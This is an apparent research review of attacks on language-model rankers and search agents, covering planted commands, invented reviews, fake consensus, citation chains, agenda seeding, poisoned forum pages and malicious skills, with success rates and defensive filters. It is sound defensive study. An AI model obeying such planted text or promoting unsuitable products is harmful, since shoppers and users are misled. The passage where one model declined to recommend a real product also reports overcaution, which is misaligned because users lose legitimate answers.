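| Unrelated, with the query once at the start | 0–18% | 9–37% | 0% |
| Unrelated, with the query three times at the start | 34–47% | 43–61% | 0% |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to manipulation. The old trick of repeating the query still worked on the specialized models but had almost no effect on GPT-4o. However, a stray sentence affected GPT-4o more than it affected the specialized models. When the sentence was at the start of the passage, GPT-4o gave a perfect grade 53% of the time, and 93% or more when it had also written the relevant passage.

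A passage with one stray sentence still answers the question, so a high rank or a grade of 2 is defensible, but a grade of 3 is not, because it means that the whole passage is dedicated to the query. The more serious problem is that the stray sentence could be an injected command, which an otherwise legitimate passage would then carry to the model. The judge also did not reliably penalize hateful content. It gave a perfect grade to 41% of passages with a hateful sentence, compared with 63% of passages with an ordinary sentence of similar length.

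Tamber and Lin also trained two classifiers to catch the altered passages. The better one missed at most 1% of the stray sentences on six collections but 9% on a collection of COVID papers. The other, trained on hateful sentences, missed between 12% and 26% of ordinary stray sentences. It also wrongly flagged 13% of genuine passages in a finance collection, perhaps because people can be rude when they write about money.

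In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a sentence that would raise a given document's rank for a given query without answering the query. They left the rest of the document unchanged. For each query, they chose documents that did not merit a high rank, five from positions 51 to 100 and the five at the bottom of a list of 1,000.

On held-out MS MARCO queries, the added sentence moved 44.5% of the mid-ranked documents and 22.2% of the bottom-ranked ones into the top ten. The best earlier methods reached 43.5% and 12.2%, so the training helped mainly with the bottom-ranked documents. On two other sets of queries, the added sentence's success rates were about 80% and 55%.

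The sentences were much less effective on other kinds of ranker. On MS MARCO, they lifted 27.6% of the middling documents into the top ten of an embedding model and 19.0% into the top ten of a language model that ranks listwise. For the bottom documents, both rates were about 5%. The procedure tries several sentences and keeps the one that ranks highest, so these rates apply to an attacker who can check the ranking before publishing. Every document had already passed a keyword search, so the test began after the step at which Chang and colleagues' plain commands failed.

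### Filtering before the model reads

If planted pages can rank, the system can still refuse to pass them on. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, a November study by five authors from Google and one from Harvard, tested a filter between the ranking and the answering model. The filter gives each of the top 100 pages a risk score:

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here r is the page's relevance score, and i measures how much the page reads like an instruction. The variable a measures signs of search spam, such as repeated query words or copied text. The products ar and ir let a and i have a different effect on highly ranked pages. Training sets the constants b and β, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The filter withholds any page whose value is above a fixed threshold and moves up the next acceptable page, until it has ten pages.

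The corpus was 5,183 scientific abstracts. Zhou and colleagues trained the filter with 655 queries, set the threshold with another 154, and tested it on 300 more. For each test query, they made four kinds of page that carried an injected command. The table shows how often the planted page was among the ten that keyword search (BM25) would pass to the model.

| Kind of page | Without the filter | With the filter |
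|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing: the query's main words repeated in the title and opening | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Doorway: a summary written for the query, followed by the command | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Near duplicate: most of a relevant abstract, with the command added | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Hidden metadata: query words in indexed fields outside the visible text | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| All four | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Reductions were similar with two other retrieval methods. On a clean copy of the corpus, the filter lowered BM25's nDCG@10 only from 0.660 to 0.658. It withheld 0.59% of clean results, slightly more than Zhou and colleagues' target of 0.5%. If those errors were spread evenly, about one search in 17 would lose a clean page from its top ten. They might not be, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an average can hide a publisher whom the filter blocks repeatedly.

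Neither signal worked as well alone as the two did together. A spam-only filter cut exposure to 0.14, averaged over the three retrieval methods, but lowered nDCG by 0.11. An instruction-only filter barely hurt the rankings but left exposure at 0.42. The combined filter cut exposure to 0.15 and lowered nDCG by about 0.001. Zhou and colleagues did not set the three filters to withhold the same share of clean pages, so the comparison can't show whether the product terms helped.

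The test conditions favored the defender. The attackers did not adapt to the filter, which had been trained on all four kinds of page, although the test commands were new. Even so, commands phrased as ordinary questions about sentiment got through half the time with one of the retrieval methods. The tests used scientific abstracts, which have no links, layout or publisher reputation, and none of the three retrieval methods used modern learned embeddings. The filter checks for spam and instructions, so it might miss a well-written page with an invented noise figure.

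A follow-up tested whether the injected commands worked. Zhou and colleagues chose 104 cases in which the planted page was in the top five, and gave the results to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, with a fact-checking task. The filter removed the planted page in 83 cases. But neither model was confirmed to have carried out an injected command even without the filter, so the follow-up could not measure whether the filter prevents hijacking. Four cases in each condition remained unclear. The two human reviewers they had planned to use were unavailable, and they fixed the automatic check after looking at preliminary labels.

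### From exposure to influence

ASR cannot exceed the exposure rate. In the keyword test, the planted pages could have succeeded in at most 94% of cases without the filter and 16% with it. How far ASR falls below those limits depends on which pages get through. Suppose 113 of the 1,129 pages exposed without the filter, about a tenth, would have succeeded. If the filter is equally likely to stop effective and ineffective commands, about 19 of the 190 remaining pages will succeed. If all 113 pages with effective commands are among those 190, the filter prevents none of the successful attacks.

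Success rates differ too much between studies to be carried over from one to another. Chang and colleagues planted a document that told the model to give a fixed one-word answer. Most of their 11 models, including several from the Qwen3 family, nearly always followed the instruction once the document ranked in the top five. Zhou and colleagues confirmed no successes with Qwen3-4B, but they used commands that asked for other tasks, shortened every page in the prompt to 450 characters, and required answers in a set format. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

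The ceiling also applies only to a single search. If an agent ran ten searches with an independent 16% chance of exposure in each, it would read at least one planted page about 82% of the time. Real searches are not independent, since the same forum page may appear in many of them. These laboratory rates also do not estimate exposure on the open web, which can only be measured by publishing pages on real platforms. A planted page that reaches the model can do some harm even if the model ignores its content, because it takes one of the ten places and may displace a useful page, such as the laboratory's noise test.

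## Laboratory tests of ranking instructions

Most tests of language-model rankers skip retrieval. The experimenter puts the planted text directly into the prompt with the competing candidates, so the model always receives it. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures only whether text inside one candidate can override the instruction to rank by relevance. A plain command in that text could override the instruction on most of the models that researchers tested in 2025.

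In earlier tests, researchers tailored each planted text to its target. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, asked Llama 2 for an affordable coffee machine from a catalogue of ten invented ones. The model almost never recommended a $199 machine until they added a string of near-gibberish to its description. The machine then usually came first, ahead of machines at $29 and $59. When they shuffled the catalogue, a string prepared for one fixed order raised the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, used real manufacturers' pages and tested planted text written by another language model. In each of 50 product categories, they tried to promote whichever of eight products the model ranked lowest. That product rose by an average of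 3.4 places on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 on GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 on Llama 3 70B. Texts prepared against GPT-4 Turbo also raised products by 2.9 places on Sonar, a Perplexity model that reads live web pages, although the researchers gave Sonar the page addresses.

### Two commands, three ways of ranking

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used fixed commands instead of fitted ones. Their passages came from TREC-DL 2019 and 2020, two sets of web searches for which human assessors had graded each passage's relevance. They added a command to a passage that should have lost and checked whether it now won.

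One command, task replacement, told the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage carried an arbitrary mark. The other, criteria change, kept the ranking task but told the model to judge relevance by the mark.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026, with 4,096 instances for each combination of model, ranking method, command and query set. The table gives ASRs on the 2019 searches, with the original figure first and the replication second.

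| Ranking method and command | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, task replacement | 91.4% / 95.7% | 100% / 100% | 98.0% / 99.0% |
| Pairwise, criteria change | 26.8% / 8.0% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Setwise, task replacement | 71.6% / 87.2% | 97.2% / 99.8% | 98.3% / 97.5% |
| Setwise, criteria change | 61.7% / 83.8% | 99.9% / 99.8% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
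| Listwise, task replacement | 20.0% / 22.1% | 78.9% / 54.6% | 59.3% / 40.3% |
| Listwise, criteria change | 28.6% / 37.9% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.8% |

The replication mostly agrees with the original. The large differences are on Qwen3-8B and in listwise ranking with task replacement, where most of the gaps are large. The low listwise rates for task replacement are weak evidence that listwise ranking resists it, because Yin and colleagues found an error in the original listwise command that made models return invalid output. They corrected the command after consulting Qian and colleagues, but left listwise task replacement out of their later analyses because the corrected command no longer matched those for the other methods.

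The criteria change in these tests is crude because it sets a criterion no shopper or searcher could want. A model that follows it picks the same passage as a model that has dropped the task, so the answer alone can't show which happened. The results don't settle whether a model would adopt a plausible but wrong standard, such as the number of lid colours on a kettle, and keep applying it across a whole list.

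The position of the command within the passage matters more than Qian and colleagues thought. They concluded that it made little difference, but in their own pairwise tests of Qwen3-32B, criteria change worked 95% of the time when placed at the end of the passage and 59% at the start. Yin and colleagues measured 95% and 58%. Most other models showed only small gaps in pairwise tests, but gaps of 10 to 20 points were common in setwise tests.

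Text length probably also affects how often an attack succeeds. Among the specialist collections that Yin and colleagues added, the attack success rate was highest on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words. It was higher on COVID papers averaging 161 words than on a collection of arguments averaging 292. They suggest that a command is less effective when it makes up a smaller share of the text. Most web pages are longer than the average text in any of these collections.

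### When a successful attack does little damage

Yin and colleagues also ran a full ranking. BM25 fetched passages for each search, and a model reranked the top 100 setwise. They planted a command in every irrelevant passage among those 100. Across 15 models, the average nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29. Most of the attacked rankers did worse than BM25 alone, which scored 0.51.

Those falls depend heavily on how many passages contain a command. Suppose a clean list begins with pages of relevance 3, 3 and 2, followed only by irrelevant pages. In each row of this table, a planted page takes first place, so the attack succeeds completely.

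| Pages with planted text | Relevance of the results, in order | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The page of relevance 2 | 2, 3, 3, then zeros | 0.85 |
| One irrelevant page | 0, 3, 3, 2, then zeros | 0.71 |
| Every irrelevant page | Ten zeros | 0 |

One of the first two rows applies to a single seller with a single page. The full-ranking test, in the last row, requires an attacker who knows which retrieved pages are irrelevant and can edit all of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely in practice.

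Attack success rates were higher on DBpedia than on TREC-DL 2019, but nDCG@10 fell much less. Yin and colleagues connect this to their finding that better rankers lose more. The effect may be partly arithmetic, since a ranker that scores 0.40 on a hard collection can't lose more than 0.40.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are easier to hijack. Pfrommer and colleagues had found limited evidence of this in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo proved more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The usual explanation is that a model has to interpret a planted command before it can follow it, and larger models are better at following all kinds of instructions.

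Yin and colleagues tested the claim on two model families in several sizes. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are for pairwise ranking with the command at the end of the passage. The nDCG@10 under attack is averaged over both commands and both positions.

| Model (billions of parameters) | ASR, task replacement | ASR, criteria change | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
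| Qwen3 (0.6) | 99.9% | 75.3% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 99.6% | 3.3% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 95.7% | 8.0% | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 90.0% | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 61.2% | 38.2% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 95.5% | 91.6% | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 99.1% | 71.0% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
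| Flan-T5 (0.8) | 4.3% | 5.5% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 (3) | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

They consider the claim confirmed as a general tendency, and the Gemma 3 results mostly support it. The trend is not due only to better rankers starting with higher scores, since the 12-billion-parameter model ended up with a much lower score than the 4-billion one. But the smallest Gemma's low ASR reflects poor ranking ability rather than resistance, because the model produced invalid output and ranked worse than BM25 even without an attack.

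The Qwen3 results are less consistent. The smallest model obeyed task replacement almost every time and was far more vulnerable to criteria change than the next two models in size. Among the larger models in both families, most rates are above 90%, which leaves little room for a trend. Where rates are lower, the trend can reverse, as it does for criteria change between the two largest Gemma models.

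The original paper also contains a contrary case. For ten trending queries, Qian and colleagues took Google's top ten pages and planted a command in the page that the model ranked last. Averaged over eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the command shifted positions by 3.5 places with Llama 3 8B but only 1.5 with Llama 3 70B. The larger model did worse when they planted commands in all the irrelevant TREC-DL passages, with its nDCG@10 falling from 0.74 to 0.07 while the smaller model's fell from 0.69 to 0.11. The web-page test is tiny, but it is their only test on whole web pages, which are what a search assistant reads. The larger model's averages in that test are all multiples of an eighth, so they probably cover only eight queries.

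Flan-T5, an older model family, is the clearest exception. It has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part reads the whole prompt in both directions and another writes the answer. The other models in the table read only from left to right. The larger Flan-T5 ranks slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, yet planted commands almost never changed its rankings. (In listwise ranking it gave no valid answers with or without an attack, so its 0% ASR there isn't evidence of resistance.) Yin and colleagues credit the design and recommend such models for building safer rankers. The design may be the reason, but Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the newer models, and results from one family can't show which difference is responsible.

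The evidence supports a narrower claim, that among models with similar training, those that follow instructions reliably tend to follow planted ones too. Training models to separate instructions from data might break that link, but none of these experiments compares models that differ only in such training.

### Winning by argument

Planted text can win a ranking with arguments for a product rather than orders to the model. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called CORE, whose most successful texts imitate either a shopper's step-by-step comparison or a customer review. Most of this content is false evidence, so a win does not show that the text overrode the ranking instruction.

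The tests used products in 15 Amazon categories, each with ten search results, and always tried to promote the last result. With whichever kind of added text worked better in each case, the product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Jin and colleagues give a success rate of 0% without the added text, but this is because their baseline was the original order, in which the product was always last.

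Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later used CORE in *SCI-Defense* to write 1,152 texts for products and web passages, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the ranker. The target reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% of queries without an attack. The 57% is well below the earlier 86.6%, though the differences in models and material could explain much of the gap.

Jin and colleagues also compared CORE with earlier methods on home and kitchen products. On GPT-4o, CORE's two kinds of argument won first place 81% and 79% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, 34% for Pfrommer and colleagues' method, and 42% for StealthRank. StealthRank, which Tang and colleagues published in 2025, searches for text that promotes a product and reads fluently enough to pass a gibberish filter. CORE had an advantage in this comparison because it worked directly with the model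 under test, while the other methods prepared their texts on a small Llama model.

People had trouble spotting the invented reviews. Twenty annotators flagged 18% of them as manipulated, compared with 12% of the unaltered descriptions. They flagged 62% of the step-by-step comparisons and nearly all of the gibberish strings.

In another test, three products each carried a different kind of planted text, either an invented review, a step-by-step comparison or gibberish. The order in which the products were listed influenced which one won. GPT-4o ranked the product with the invented review first about three quarters of the time when it was listed first, but 26.5% of the time when it was listed third, after the comparison and the gibberish. If many sellers used such text, a seller's place in the search results would again decide much of the outcome.

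### A detector for persuasion

*SCI-Defense* is a reply to CORE, which three of its four authors also worked on. It argues that an honest listing mostly describes the product, while CORE's texts try to persuade the ranker. In one example, an invented review disparaged rival car hoses by name and moved the hose it promoted from tenth place to first.

Their detector asks a language model to score each candidate from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads to a verdict. It combines the scores as

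S = max(Σ wⱼsⱼ, b), where b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

sⱼ is the score for device j, wⱼ is its weight, and m is the highest of the five scores. If m is below 0.65, b is zero. The detector flags a candidate when S reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking. The judge scores in steps of 0.1. A highest score of 0.7 gives an S of 0.53, which is too low for a flag, but 0.8 gives 0.59, so in practice one device scored at 0.8 is enough to flag a candidate. Two other checks, which use less computation, look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance.

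The detector caught 89.6% of CORE's step-by-step comparisons and 96.2% of its invented reviews. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product or page into the top three. On Amazon listings it caught at least 97% of each kind, but on web passages it caught 50% of the comparisons and 77% of the reviews.

The detector also flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. Most listings are presumably honest, so even this low rate could produce more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 listings carried CORE text, the detector would flag about 93 of them and about 119 honest listings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector would produce many false flags in a large catalogue, and they record the reason for each flag so that a seller can appeal.

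The detector displaces fewer honest items than the obvious alternatives do. On a smaller set of queries, rewriting every listing in neutral language blocked 98 of 105 successful attacks, and cutting every listing to 500 characters blocked 104, as many as the detector. But rewriting pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the detector.

A simple length check nearly matched the detector on CORE's texts, which were more than three times as long as honest ones. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts. This made the length check useless, but it also made the attacks much weaker, and they reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases instead of 51%. The detector barely helped against the shortened attacks, reducing their success rate to between 15% and 19%.

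Its larger gaps are in other kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Appeals to authority, or fake popularity | 100% |
| Invented expert quotations | 70% |
| StealthRank text | 22% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
| A more confident tone | 2% |
| Stuffed keywords | 2% |
| A list of every conceivable use and user | 1% |

The persuasion judge flagged none of the StealthRank texts, while the check for unnatural strings flagged 22% of them. Most of the texts in the table that inflated relevance went undetected. These misses matter less than the low detection rates suggest, because many of the texts did little to raise their products' ranks. Quotations, citations, statistics, tone and keywords each improved the target product's rank in only 13% or 14% of queries, and the list of uses did so in 17.5%.

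Yu and colleagues did not test the detector on the plain commands that worked well for Qian and colleagues, or on attackers who knew how its scoring worked. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the candidates and judged the persuasion. Using one model for all three may have made the attacks easier to recognize, although GPT-4o gave similar results when it judged a subset. Yu and colleagues list the company TopCited.ai among their affiliations and say it already uses the detector.

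### What supplied candidates leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which candidates the model would read. Pfrommer and colleagues hosted real pages for Sonar, but they also directed it to those pages. The attack success rates therefore measure how often an attack works once the model reads the planted text. In Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests, plain commands were never retrieved.

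The prompts were also easy to attack. Qian and colleagues' pairwise prompt contains the query, the two passages and a question about which is more relevant. It includes no warning that a passage might contain instructions, so the high ASRs apply to rankers without that precaution, which an operator could easily add.

Finally, the tested models are small or old. The replication used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4.1-mini, and the newest models in the CORE tests date from 2025. Hidden commands have almost never worked in tests on search agents from 2026.

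## Laboratory tests of search and research agents

A ranker answers one fixed question about the texts it is given, whereas a search agent chooses what to search for, reads the results, can search again, and writes a recommendation in its own words. The agent can also ignore every page and answer from its training. Planted commands rarely work on search agents. Planted false evidence works much more often, although its success varies greatly with the model and the task.

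### Planted results among real ones

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a system called SearchGEO to test agents built on 13 models. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, legal problems and consumer software, and invented a product or service for each question. The agents' searches returned real Google results saved earlier, and in the attacks, planted results replaced the top ones. Each model faced every question seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of planted result, for a total of 308 cases per model, including 264 attacks.

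An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the invented product, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. No model recommended an invented product when the search results contained no planted content. The planted results always appeared in the agent's first search, so the attack success rates (ASRs) below measure how often an attack works once the planted content has reached the agent.

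| Planted results | Results replaced | Average ASR | Highest ASR of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command, in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim, such as an invented study, in the same parts of the page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Claim that appears only in the search result's short summary | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority: one source with invented credentials | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
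| Fake consensus: three sources that seem unrelated and agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain: a forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands succeeded twice in 572 attempts, both times on one of Google's Gemini Flash models. Gemini 3 Flash provides the clearest comparison between commands and false evidence. It recommended the invented product in 1 of 44 cases when the hidden text was a command and in 8 of 44 when it was a claim. The model evidently processed the hidden text and sometimes accepted its claims, but almost never followed its commands. The other models rarely recommended the product in either case, so their results don't show whether they rejected the hidden text or overlooked it.

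A model can refuse a command without knowing anything about the product, but to reject an invented clinical trial, it has to find out whether the trial exists.

The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures average six kinds of attack, three of which almost never work, so they understate what an attacker who chose the effective kinds could achieve. In the fake-consensus cases, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product 73% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5% overall) and GPT-5.4-nano (6.4%) did worse than the larger models from the same developers. Chen and colleagues warn that people who use a cheaper model may get weaker protection without knowing it.

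ASR doesn't count answers that moved toward the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues had a model score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had shifted from the one the tested model gave with clean results. The shift was at least 0.3 in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks and 2.5% of failed hidden-command attacks. The 2.5% gives a rough idea of how often ordinary variation between runs produces a shift that large.

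### Several voices are worth more than several copies

In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted sources. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that agreed and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single institutional source made almost no difference. Position didn't matter much either, as three agreeing sources succeeded in 77% of cases at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Each condition had only about 44 cases, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of position.

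Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, but the agent wrongly treats different names and page types as proof that sources are independent.

The more resistant models got their low rates in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged some results as looking coordinated and based its answer on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate was 9.1%. Chen and colleagues think GPT-5.4-mini relied on prior knowledge. That works well for password managers, which its training data covers at length, but it should work less well for products released after the model was trained.

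### Rejecting real products and installing fake ones

Agent skills are add-on packages that teach an AI agent a new task, such as booking travel. If an assistant recommends a malicious skill and supplies the command to install it, the user may need only one keystroke to run it. Chen and colleagues wrote ten scenarios in which a user wanted a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and tested them on the two models that had resisted best.

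| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results: no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean results: dismissed OpenClaw or its skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fake consensus: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude's perfect resistance is weak evidence of robustness here, because it didn't recommend the real product either. An agent that never recommends anything will always have an ASR of zero. Any test of resistance therefore needs clean cases where the agent should recommend something.

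Claude's dismissals of OpenClaw seem to have depended on the stakes. It did not dismiss OpenClaw in four scenarios where the skill would only read information, such as tracking flight prices rather than booking flights, though it still gave no useful answer in three of them. It also made no false rejections in 11 clean cases about other products, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

GPT's error was broader, with GPT-5.4-mini accepting 17 of 18 invented skills across three agent systems and the larger GPT-5.5 accepting 16. GPT-5.4-mini accepted all four skills that were promoted only by hidden page text, though such text had never worked on it in the main test. Chen and colleagues don't separate commands from claims in those four cases. The samples are small, but a model's record on antivirus software is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar software.

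### What one page can do

An invented product is harder for an attacker to promote, because the agent finds no trace of it anywhere else. Most sellers want to promote something that exists. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested that case with requests for ranked lists of real businesses. They saved the pages that two Claude models had found, edited one page that already mentioned the target business, and gave the models the same pages in the same order. An attacking model had up to 20 attempts to get the target to first place, and saw the result of each.

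The attack succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, each using one of 23 editing techniques. When Caville and colleagues tried the successful edits again in fresh sessions, they worked 80.5% of the time on average. An attacker who picked a technique at random and refined it would therefore succeed in roughly 40% of later sessions. One of the two models was Claude Sonnet 5, a successor to Sonnet 4.6, which SearchGEO never fooled. Plain statements about the ranking, and ready-made lists with the target at the top, generally worked better than commands, though how much better depended on the model.

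In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a seller could promote a product that was wrong for the user. They collected 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs. Each request came with a shortlist of products and a set of source pages. They rewrote one seller's page to favour a product that fitted the request less well than the best one, or that broke a firm requirement. The page might claim a feature the product lacks, or leave out that a feature costs extra. For comparison, they wrote an honest version of the page in the same format.

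| Model | Target in top three: honest page | Target in top three: manipulated page | Top pick breaks a requirement: honest page | Top pick breaks a requirement: manipulated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

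The figures under manipulation are averages across eight realistic page styles, such as a buyer's guide or an FAQ. Suitable products mostly stayed on the list. With Gemma, the top three still included at least one of the best choices 67.9% of the time, down from 71.2%. A shopper would often see a good kettle in second or third place, below one that didn't meet the request.

The target product reached the top three 58.6% of the time even when Gemma's answer identified the product's shortcoming, compared with 92.8% of the time when the answer missed it.

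A page can have some influence without praising a product. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) used a language model to rewrite one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles so that it named an invented brand once. The rewrites were not allowed to include recommendations, claims of superiority or commands. The researchers then searched the collection with questions that didn't mention the brand.

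For questions modelled on the article, the passage with a brand from the article's own field was among the top ten 82.2% of the time, and GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 62.7% of its answers. For broader questions about the field, the figures were 48.0% and 35.3%. GPT-5-mini presented the brand as an option worth considering in 45.3% of answers to the narrow questions and 24.6% of answers to the broad ones. The retrieval rates would presumably be much lower on the open web, because a collection of 1,000 articles contains few competing passages for any one question. GPT-5-mini's behaviour after retrieval is more likely to carry over. Even for the broad questions, it named the brand in 66.8% of answers when it received the passage.

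### A criterion that nobody asked for

In these tests, the planted text promoted or simply named a particular product or business. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead changed the criteria for judging candidates, a method they call agenda seeding. The attacker gives no instructions and only introduces a fictitious measure for comparing candidates. For instance, a page about kettles might present a made-up "hinge score" as a standard part of any comparison.

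This criteria change is far more plausible than the arbitrary marks in the ranker experiments. It works well on research agents because what they read shapes what they search for next. An agent that has read about the hinge score may search for hinge scores and find them only on pages the attacker wrote.

Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research sessions in a closed test environment and gave each kind of attack the same budget. Agenda seeding made the attacker's target the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection and ordinary generative engine optimization (GEO) had almost no effect. The result shows that an agent can apply an outsider's standard throughout an investigation. Whether that overrides the user's objective depends on how much of the standard the request had already specified.

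### Why rankers obeyed commands that agents ignored

Planted commands won more than 90% of the time against many rankers but 0.3% of the time in SearchGEO. The experiments differed in nearly every respect, so the results don't conflict.

| | Ranker experiments | SearchGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini | 13 mostly newer models |
| Task | Pick from a few supplied passages | Research a question and write a recommendation |
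| Planted command | Visible, in a short passage | Hidden, in one of ten web results |
| What counts as a win | The model names the passage | The model recommends a product that does not exist |

The models may explain some of the difference, since developers have trained newer ones to distrust instructions in web pages, but the task clearly matters too. SearchGEO and SafeGEO both tested DeepSeek V4 Flash. One source with forged authority led it to recommend an invented product 22.7% of the time, while one manipulated seller page got a real product into its top three 72.6% of the time. A model that must fill a list from a fixed set of real candidates has less opportunity to refuse, and a ranker has even less.

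The form of the command could also explain part of the gap. A model may be less likely to follow a command that is hidden from human readers, and SearchGEO did not test visible commands. SafeGEO did include pages with text addressed to AI systems, and these pages got the target into the top three 76% of the time with Gemma and 96% with Devstral. But they also used headings and repeated search terms to make the product stand out, so the command may have contributed little.

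The rankers' prompts did not warn about planted instructions, but neither did the agents' prompts in SearchGEO's main test, so a missing warning does not explain the difference.

Qian and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues tested either rankers or agents. None gave the same commands to the same models in both settings, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributes. The lack of tests on commercial products is a larger gap. Luo and colleagues classified 34 studies published up to September 2026 and found none that tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product. Only about a quarter dealt with the planning stage, where agenda seeding works.

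### Forum pages that keep coming back

SearchGEO put its planted pages at the top of the results, but a real attacker has to get them there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that a research agent may be easier to target than it seems, because its dozens of unpredictable searches often return the same pages. Many of these are user-generated content (UGC), pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and wikis.

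Three researchers at Cornell Tech put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. One product-comparison video came up for 11 questions. An attacker who adds a comment to such a page doesn't have to guess the user's wording or outrank other pages.

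To test this without touching the live web, Zhang and colleagues built software that sat between the agents and the search engine. Whenever the search engine returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the page's summary in the results, promoting an invented product or business. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered summary reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
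| Report mentioned the invented name, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the invented name, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of reports when the altered summary was returned, and in 22% to 37% of all reports. A mention is less than a top ranking, but it could be quite valuable to an unknown restaurant.

Because thirteen words are a large addition to a summary of about 25, Zhang and colleagues also tested whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of three of them. The addition was at most 4% of the text that the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of reports by agents that had seen it still mentioned the name. The topic mattered more than the length. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports by agents that had seen it, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%.

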